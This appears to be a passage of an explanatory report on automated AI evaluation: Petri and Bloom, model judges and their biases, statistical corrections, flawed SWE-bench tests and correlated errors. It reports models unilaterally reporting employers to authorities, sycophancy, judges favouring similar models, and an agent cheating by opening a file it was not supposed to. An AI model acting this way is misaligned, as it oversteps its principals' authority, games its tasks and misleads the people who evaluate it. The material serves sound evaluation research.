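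Petri's judge scored each conversation on 36 scales, from deceiving the user to being funny. It had to quote the transcript first and base its explanation on those quotations, which made it less likely to invent details. Anthropic noticed that judges sometimes gave high "misaligned behavior" scores to behavior the instructions told them to ignore. Adding a scale for "disappointing behavior" and a few others seemed to help, since judges could record that behavior there instead.

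For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models served as testers and the same five as judges, to limit the influence of any one of them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new instructions but used fewer testers and judges:

| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 111 | 181 |
| Testers | 5 | 2 |
| Judges | 5 | 3 |
| Conversations per target | 555 | 362 |
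| Scores per target | 2,775 | 1,086 |

The second version produced less than half as many scores per target but covered 63% more situations. The first version's 2,775 scores all came from 111 paragraphs. Using more testers and judges made the results depend less on any one model but added no new subjects.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results in October, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 led in January. Anthropic warns that only the differences between models mean much. The absolute scores depend on how many of the instructions could bring out a behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

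The models acting as testers also needed testing. Early versions asked leading questions, gave up after one refusal or badgered the target until it gave in. In an experiment on whether a model would report wrongdoing on its own initiative, the tester sometimes asked the target whether any authorities should know, so those conversations tested whether the target would follow a hint. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the tester, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of conversations and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Flawed conversations like these still add to the test count.

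The wrongdoing experiment also shows that a tool like this can help researchers find behavior that an average score would not reveal. Researchers read Petri's conversations with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and noted four factors that might influence whether a model reports its employer. They then varied each factor separately across several models. Models were more likely to act when they worked independently, when the company's leaders were involved, and when the company was really doing something wrong. Dramatic hints in the documents had a measurable effect on only two Claude models. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the sea, although the documents described the dumping as harmless.

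For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers revised the old instructions to make the situations more believable, and added a filter that makes the tester rewrite implausible messages. The revised instructions made the tests weaker in one respect, because they moved opportunities for misbehaviour later in the conversation and surrounded them with ordinary material, and some targets missed them. A target that misses the opportunity gets a good score, even though the test hasn't shown whether it would have misbehaved.

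Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, when it released version 3.0 in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes Petri's independence from any AI company will make its results more credible. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

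The institute's red team now develops the tool with Meridian Labs, whose *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 built-in seed instructions and 38 scales, with up to 30 turns per conversation. One instruction concerns sycophancy towards a user having a manic episode, and one scale covers unprompted sycophancy by the target. A full run typically takes a few hours.

Version 3.0 also has an add-on called Dish, which runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in real use. The version history lists smaller updates up to 3.0.9. In 3.0.6, Meridian Labs stopped runs from crashing when a judge refuses to grade a conversation, as models sometimes do with harmful material. The conversation now stays in the log without a score. These ungraded conversations are worth counting separately, because they may include some of the worst ones.

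### Bloom

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one particular behaviour. One example is delusional sycophancy, in which a model confirms a user's fantastical beliefs. A user might claim to communicate with a pet by telepathy, and the model might encourage the idea when it should gently bring the user back to reality.

Bloom works in four stages. A model first expands the researcher's description into a detailed account of the behaviour and how it might arise. It then invents scenarios, each with a user, a setting and instructions for the target. Next, it plays the user and supplies any tool results. Finally, a judge model scores each conversation, and another model summarises the whole set. As in the postal example, the main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more out of 10.

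For the release, the researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, with 100 conversations per model for each behaviour. They ran the whole process three times, using new scenarios each time, for a total of 19,200 conversations. The tests took only a few days to design and generate.

To see whether the judge could be trusted, the researchers scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two graders put the conversations in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions using those models' mistakes.

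Because the sample has only 40 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.86 is wide, running from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The conversations covered 12 behaviours, with three or four conversations for each, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the judge recognises any one behaviour.

A correlation also doesn't detect errors that shift every score equally. If a judge always scores conversations two points higher than a person would, it puts them in the same order and the correlation is almost perfect, but conversations that a person would score 5 or 6 count as failures. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Claude Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most consistently on the low and high scores, which matter most for a tool that counts clear cases.

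The choice of tester can change the result as much as the choice of target. In one experiment, the target had instructions to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation. When GPT-5 was the tester, the target scored on average only about one point higher than the same model without the instructions. With the other testers, the difference was about six points, although the scenarios and the judge were the same. A low score can therefore mean either that the target behaves well or that the tester failed to draw out the behaviour.

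Testers also differ in the scenarios they invent. When the researchers had several models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. Gupta and colleagues advise publishing the full settings with any Bloom result. They also advise against using Bloom to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

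### What more tests add

Once a tester is running, another 10,000 tests take little human effort. Extra tests can turn up unusual kinds of question, which is partly why Perez and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands. Repeated runs also help, but more for some scenarios than for others. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times. Some almost always brought out the behaviour and others almost never did, so further runs of either kind would add little. Scenarios with middling scores varied a lot from run to run.

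But, as with variants of one template, many similar tests can cover less than a few varied ones. Suppose customers write to the postal assistant about 1,000 topics, and it handles ten of them badly. One tester writes a million prompts, all about the same 20 topics. If those 20 are no more likely than the others to be bad, the tester has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing all ten. Another tester writes 1,000 prompts, one on each topic, and reaches all ten. It will still miss some of the problems if the assistant fails on those topics only occasionally, so it is often best to cover many topics first and then run more tests on the suspicious ones.

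A team needs a way to measure how varied its tests are. Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that one question shares with another. They compared each question with 1,000 others and recorded the closest match. A lower score means more varied questions, so a tester that keeps asking about invisibility in the same phrases gets a high score.

Counting shared words can mislead, however. "What does 250 g cost inland?" and "What does 250 g cost abroad?" differ in one word but need different prices. "Surely it's only €2" and "I'm certain you're overcharging me by half" share almost no words but test the same weakness. Another approach converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar meanings lie close together. When the researchers did this with the Anthropic dataset, the model-written and human-written questions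 formed separate clusters. A simple boundary could separate 99% of them, although people who read random examples struggled to tell them apart. The researchers weren't sure that this was a good measure.

With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten different scenarios, each in five versions. The model that summarises the results rated how varied each set was from the conversations alone, and its ratings closely followed the setting. This makes it useful for spotting repetition, but not for checking whether the ten scenarios include the ones that matter.

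Varied scenarios can still have a uniform style. Anthropic compared the user messages in Petri with messages from real people and found that Petri's simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. A thousand such users may not include anyone like the postal customer who types only "600g how much".

### Gaps in the description

No measure of diversity can reveal a subject missing from the whole set. The postal company's description mentions false claims about prices, so a tester that follows it will write no conversations about delivery times, even if the assistant agrees with every customer who says parcels to Australia arrive overnight. The description also covers only an assistant that accepts the claim or praises the customer. The judge works from the same description, so it may give a low score to an assistant that ignores the mistake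 and sells a €2 label for the 600 g parcel.

Magooda and colleagues warn that poorly designed definitions and guidelines produce no immediate warning signs. The system still runs thousands of conversations and reports a percentage, and a team that trusts that percentage may make its product worse.

Examples can have as much influence as definitions. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to test whether models favour themselves when they are supposed to be neutral. Without an example, the tester designed a different kind of test, which the researchers also considered valid. When they added one example from an earlier study, the measured rates of self-favouring rose for all four models, but further examples of the same kind made little difference. A company that supplies one example conversation about a stubborn shopkeeper may get a hundred tests about stubborn shopkeepers.

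Models aren't yet much help with finding the gaps. Anthropic reported in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, but good at producing variations once a person had supplied an idea. When writing seed instructions for Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers spent most of their time collecting ideas from real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. They then tried drafts on several models, including older ones that misbehave more readily, and read the conversations to see whether the tester had understood the task. The postal company could collect ideas from its complaints. A single letter from a customer whose parcel didn't reach Australia overnight would give the tester a subject missing from another million conversations about prices.

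## How far can a model be trusted to grade another model?

Once a team has chosen its test conversations, a person or a model has to decide which replies are acceptable. If employees of the postal company spent two minutes on each of 10,000 replies, grading would take more than 330 hours. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) got 5,003 verdicts from GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, in about 14 minutes for less than two dollars. A company can afford to have a model grade every reply at that price, but this is useful only if the grades are reliable.

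### Three forms of grading

Suppose a customer asks what it costs to send 600 g inland. The company can give the judge the correct answer, €4, and ask whether the reply matches it. The judge then only has to recognise that "four euros" and "€4.00" mean the same thing, and doesn't need the price list. This form of grading suits questions with one right answer.

For open-ended replies, the company can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, such as "quotes the right price" and "does not promise a delivery date". For each criterion, the judge gives a yes or no, or a score. It can apply the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time. Rao and Callison-Burch mainly used a separate request for each criterion, because a good impression on one can influence the verdict on the next.

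The company can also show the judge two replies and ask which is better. Small differences are easier to see side by side, but ten versions of the assistant make 45 pairs to compare. Comparisons also don't measure how often the assistant fails, because one reply can win even when both quote the wrong price.

### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues made the first systematic study of general-purpose chat models as judges. They wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects from mathematics to travel writing. They also ran a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. They then compared GPT-4's preferences with about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 by visitors. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each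 other.

The same study found several ways to mislead a judge, including changing the order of the answers. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and the inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. This was a hard test because the two answers were often nearly equally good. To reduce the effect of order, Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders.

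"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested model graders on 23 answers that contained a list, each padded with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer to the original 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In mathematics, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems on its own, but the wrong answer it was grading misled it. The number of errors fell to six when it reasoned through the problem before grading, and to three when it had a reference solution.

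Those judges are obsolete, but verdicts on close comparisons are still unstable. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) uses a judge's token probabilities to calculate how likely the judge was to prefer the first of two items. For 43% of the pairs, the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8. If the judge graded such a pair twice, its verdicts would differ at least 32% of the time.

### Agreement and chance

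An agreement of 80% can be good or worthless, depending on how often two graders would agree by luck. If two people each pick the better of two answers by tossing a coin, they agree half the time. If each accepts 90% of replies at random, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6 on the coin-tossers' task, but 82% gives a kappa of zero on the second task. For scales with several levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

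Rao and Callison-Burch show how much this matters with current models. They sampled material that people had already graded for seven public benchmarks and gave it to three inexpensive judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On yes-or-no criteria for chemistry answers and health advice, the judges matched the human verdict between 70% and 80% of the time. On criteria with several levels, they had to hit the exact level:

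| Material | Three model judges | Human raters | A rule that ignores the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 14–30% | 51% | |
| Single dialogue turns (FED-Turn) | 58–61% | 64% | |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 47–57% | 65% | |
| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 58–61% | 73% | |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 59–66% | 62% | |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 39–55% | | 60% |
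| Long answers (LFQA) | 65–72% | 55% | 68% |

The human figures come from comparing each rater with the average of the others. On the long answers, the judges seem to beat people, but they do only about as well as a rule based solely on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer. On the assistant replies, a rule that always gives the same score beats all three.

The essay results probably make the judges look worse than they are. The judges graded lower than the raters on average, and the researchers rounded up the nearly half of the raters' averages that fell exactly between two levels, which widened the gap. The judges also worked from the researchers' wording of the criteria, while the raters had each benchmark's original instructions. More reasoning and more expensive models changed the numbers but not the study's main conclusions.

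*Judging the Judges* (2024) tested 11 judges on a simple grading task where people rarely disagree. It notes that developers mostly use judges for harder tasks, where people often disagree and there is no firm standard to measure a judge against.

### Ten failures among 10,000 replies

Raw agreement is most misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the postal assistant gives 10,000 replies, of which 10 are unacceptable. The judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable replies:

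| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable replies | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Acceptable replies | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109 | 9,891 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 99% of the replies, but only one flag in twelve is a real failure. A company that reported every flag as a failure would put the failure rate at 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate. A judge that accepted every reply would be right about 99.9% of them and find no failures. Kappa partly reflects this difference, at 0.15 for the first judge and zero for the second.

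The same judge's flags are much more reliable when failures are common. If 1,200 of the 10,000 replies were unacceptable, it would catch 1,080 and wrongly flag 88, so 92% of its flags would be right. A company that checked its judge on an early, faulty prototype could therefore trust the judge's flags on the finished product far too much.

### From the flag rate to the failure rate

If the company knows the judge's two error rates, it can work backwards. Let r be the true failure rate. Flags come from failures that the judge catches and from acceptable replies that it wrongly flags:

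flag rate = catch rate × r + false-alarm rate × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.001, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. Its example is a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. With this judge, a system that is never right would score 30% and a perfect system would score 90%. Scores are too high for systems with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it.

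The company has to estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with human ones, and small mistakes in these estimates have large effects. If the company estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula gives 21 failures in 10,000 instead of 10. If it estimates 1.1%, the formula gives a negative number of failures.

Lee and colleagues calculate the uncertainty from three sample sizes: n replies that only the judge graded, and two sets that people graded as well, with g acceptable and b unacceptable replies. Writing f for the flag rate, a for the false-alarm rate and c for the catch rate, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

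[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × a(1 − a)/g + r² × c(1 − c)/b] / (c − a)².

Suppose the company has 10,000 machine-graded replies, plus 1,000 acceptable and 100 unacceptable replies that people checked. The standard error is then 37 failures in 10,000, more than three times the number the company is trying to measure. About 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. Even if the company knew both error rates exactly, the standard error would still be 12. If people had graded all 10,000 replies, it would have been about 3.

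The correction is more useful for common failures. For the judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers, Lee and colleagues show a case in which about 200 human-graded answers give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. They advise starting with about ten right answers and ten wrong ones, then collecting more of whichever kind adds most to the uncertainty. For the postal assistant, that kind is acceptable replies, which are easy to find. If the company needs unacceptable replies, it can get them by red-teaming, but the judge may catch those more or less easily than the failures ordinary customers meet.

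The judge's error rates can also differ between systems. Suppose the company's new assistant writes longer replies than the old one, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of long replies but only 1% of short ones. The new assistant will look about one percentage point worse even if it is equally good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, and notes that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to include the two error rates in the estimate and let them vary by type of output.

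### Correcting many machine grades with a few human ones

A team can also skip the error rates and measure directly how far the judge's average is off. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. People grade a small random sample, the judge grades the same sample and a much larger one, and the estimate is

judge's average on the large sample + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the small sample.

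Suppose the judge accepts 88% of 10,000 replies. Employees grade another 500 and accept 420, or 84%. The judge accepts 445 of the same 500, or 89%, which is five points too high. The corrected estimate is 88% − 5% = 83%.

The estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as both samples come from the same source. But a bad judge makes it less precise. The variance is roughly

variance of the judge's grades / large sample + variance of (human − judge) / small sample,

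and the second part shrinks only if people grade more replies. If the judge wrongly accepted 40 of the 500 and wrongly rejected 15, the standard error is 1.50 percentage points. The 500 human grades alone would have given 1.64. A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain human average does slightly better, at 1.39. All the judge's work on 10,000 replies has made 500 human grades worth about 700.

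The human grades are still necessary when there are several judges, because an error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*.

### At most twice the data

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any such correction could gain. They considered pass-or-fail grades, a random sample graded by people, and any method that gives the right answer on average and uses nothing but the grades. The best method multiplies the value of each human grade by at most

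1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the human and the judge's grades. Their main theorem says that if the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the target gives acceptable responses, then ρ² is at most 0.5. The human grades are then worth at most twice as much, even if the judge grades a billion responses.

Under the theorem's condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Its mistakes are the failures it misses plus its false alarms, and the failures to find are those it misses plus those it catches. Missed failures count toward both totals, so the judge must raise at least one false alarm for every failure it catches, which means at least half of its flags are wrong.

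The theorem applies to the example with ten failures in 10,000, because the judge was right less often (99% of the time) than the assistant (99.9%). In that example ρ² is only 0.07, so a thousand human grades with this judge's help are worth no more than about 1,080 without it.

For the same reason, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge can rank good models. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the key. Model A gets those 80 and 5 more right, and model B gets the 80 and 10 more. The extra correct answers count as wrong because they contradict the key, and the models' remaining answers count as right because they repeat the judge's mistakes. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B 90, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the models get every question right that the judge does, and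 they found a milder version when Llama 3 70B judged the ten best models on MMLU.

A grading model with a 99% agreement rate can still get each model's score wrong by up to one percentage point in either direction. Without further information, it can reliably rank two models only if their true scores are more than two points apart.

The experiments gave smaller gains than the theorem allows. On MMLU and on Zheng and colleagues' questions, the best possible gain stayed below a factor of two almost everywhere, even when GPT-4 judged the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B. It exceeded two when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped a little. These models are out of date, but the theorem doesn't depend on any particular generation of models.

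The limit rises if the judge is clearly better at grading than the target is at its task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many it rises to 20. This can happen when a company runs a small, cheap model and pays for a stronger judge, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge given the price list only has to compare two numbers, while the assistant has to understand what the customer wants to send. A developer with plenty of human grades can also train a specialised judge.

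The theorem also assumes that people grade a random sample. Suppose the employees instead read all 109 flagged replies and 891 of the accepted ones. They will find nine failures, whereas a random 1,000 replies would contain about one, so the judge is very useful for finding things to fix. But it hardly improves the upper bound on the failure rate. If the 891 accepted replies are all fine, up to 33 failures may remain among the other accepted ones, or 42 in total. A random 1,000 with one failure would give a bound of about 47.

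### Hand-written tests fail too

Someone sceptical of model graders might prefer tests written by programmers, which give the same result each time and don't favour long answers. SWE-bench Verified, for many months a standard measure of how well models write software, uses such tests. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault report in an open-source project. The model changes the code, and it passes if the changed code passes both the tests that came with the original repair and regression tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

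OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task never named, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task never mentioned. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

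The flawed problems make up 59.4% of the 138, which is 82 problems, or 16% of the full set of 500. The 138 are not a random sample, so the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the others would score 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tests may have accounted for much of the gap between that score and 100%.

For the audit, OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, so the engineers were likely to see tests that reject correct solutions, but not tests that accept wrong ones. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it examined had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. This can help a model pass even a flawed test, since a model that has memorized the original repair may also have memorized the name "get_annotation". OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI rates it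 "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Programmers can at least repair such a test once they find the fault, and it will then give the same result every time. A judge's mistakes are harder to trace to a cause, but a judge can accept a correct solution that nobody foresaw.

### When the rule decides the result

Graders also need a rule for what counts as success, even when they agree on what happened. An agent might complete a task by cheating, for example by finding the expected answer in a file it was not supposed to open. METR, which measures time horizons, had to decide how to score cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success.

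The second figure is about 24 times the first, and far above 16 hours, the point past which METR had said its measurements were unreliable. More test runs would not settle whether to count cheating as success or failure. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have done the work for some of those tasks if it had found no shortcut.

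Businesses meet the same difficulty with more ordinary rules. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, ran a pilot matching 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Its report, *Testing Real-World Generative AI Systems*, gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether a reply keeps to its source documents. Some versions require the documents to support every statement in the reply, while others require only that the documents don't contradict it. If the postal assistant says a parcel to Australia takes six days, and the documents give no delivery times, the reply fails the first version and passes the second.

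### Lessons from Singapore

The applications in the pilot included a hospital's report summariser, an airport's chatbot and a bank's email writer. Testers used model judges and human reviewers about equally often, each for 13 or 14 of the 17 applications. The foundation did not ask for the test results, so its lessons are based on the participants' experience, not on measurements of their judges' accuracy.

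Participants found they had to use model judges for qualities such as tone, translation and religious sensitivity, where an expert would otherwise have had to do the grading. They advised writing careful instructions for the judge, comparing its grades extensively with human ones, and continuing to monitor it in case it starts to fail unnoticed. The consultancy PwC warned that a judge from the same model family as the application might be biased, but had not yet seen this in its own tests. Ragas, which makes evaluation software, recommended that human reviewers write down a reason for each verdict, because "fail" alone doesn't help anyone improve the judge.

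A judge that weighs every fact in a medical summary equally may give a high general score to a summary that gets the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report wrong, an error that could make the whole summary useless. At Changi General Hospital, the testing firm Softserve therefore added two checks that needed no judge. One script compared the facts the application had extracted with facts an expert had confirmed. Another used those facts to work out which follow-up the medical guideline recommends. These checks took more effort, but they also showed at which step a bad summary had gone wrong.

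Most testers used only a few hundred test cases. In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts per category of risk will catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases. The actual chance is 63%, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000 prompts. With that many prompts, there would be about nine real failures, and a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies would raise about 920 false alarms.

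## Do models share the blind spots they are meant to find?

The postal company could try to catch more failures by adding a second judge and rejecting any reply that either judge flags. Suppose each judge misses 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, the second judge misses a tenth of the failures that got past the first, so 1% escape both. If the two judges make exactly the same mistakes, the second catches nothing the first missed, and 10% still escape.

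Most pairs of judges lie somewhere in between. If each misses a share q of the failures, and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + φ × q × (1 − q).

The correlation φ is 0 when the judges' misses are independent and 1 when they are identical. If each judge misses 10% of failures (q = 0.1) and φ = 0.4, both judges miss the same 4.6% of failures. The second judge catches just over half of the failures that the first one missed, whereas an independent judge would catch 90%.

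Models from different companies can easily make the same mistake. Suppose sending 600 g inland used to cost €3, and most web pages that list the price still show €3. Two models trained on those pages may both accept a reply that quotes the old price, unless they have the current price list.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers had the same hope for separately written programs. In the 1980s, some proposed using two versions of a program as pseudo-oracles for each other, accepting any output on which they agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

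Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program entered the experiment after passing its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

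Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If their failures had been independent, with the same individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The published counts also show how much a second program could still help. On average, a single program failed on 702 of the million tests, while two programs failed together on about 13, averaged over all possible pairs. That is far fewer failures than with one program alone, but about 36 times the 0.4 expected if the programs had failed independently.

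Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. In a preliminary analysis, about half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and all the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Ordinary testing may also remove unusual mistakes more easily, so common ones make up more of those that remain.

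The experiment covered one task and fairly short programs, most of them by people with little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming disputed it, and the researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers had originally concluded only that several versions together might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they said the method could still be useful.

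### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in the results of two public leaderboards that rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. This avoids counting agreement on correct answers.

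| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

After the researchers allowed for other differences, models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. The estimates also imply about 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face, and more than 13 on HELM, between two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

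The random baseline is easy to beat, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the effect, since good models would agree on the correct answer and the leaderboard would count their agreement as a shared mistake. The measure only covers questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that covers all the questions and corrects for accuracy, with the same form as Cohen's kappa.

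Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, so they agree by chance on 65.3%. If they agree on 80%, that is 14.7 points above chance out of a possible 34.7, which gives a similarity of 0.42. The full measure uses the probabilities each model assigns to each option, so it distinguishes a near-tie from a confident choice.

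Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the overlap expected from their accuracy. Harder questions increased this similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for the trend. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they provide weaker evidence about mistakes in open-ended replies.

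### Judges that favour similar models

When one language model grades another, shared mistakes can bias the grades in the other model's favour. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models used as judges recognise and favour their own text. A company can avoid this by choosing a judge other than the model it is testing, but Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour other models that make mistakes similar to their own.

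Researchers asked 39 models 8,707 questions, both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version, at 41% compared with 51%.

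Across all the models, those more similar to a judge tended to get higher grades from it. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and grade was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher grades. A direct test would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

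Kim and colleagues found a related pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

### How many votes does a panel have?

A panel of judges from several developers should reduce the influence of any one model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 items.

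The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391. The formula that discounts repeated variants of a test template applies to judges as well, and gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes.

If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

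Choosing one judge per model family didn't help. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

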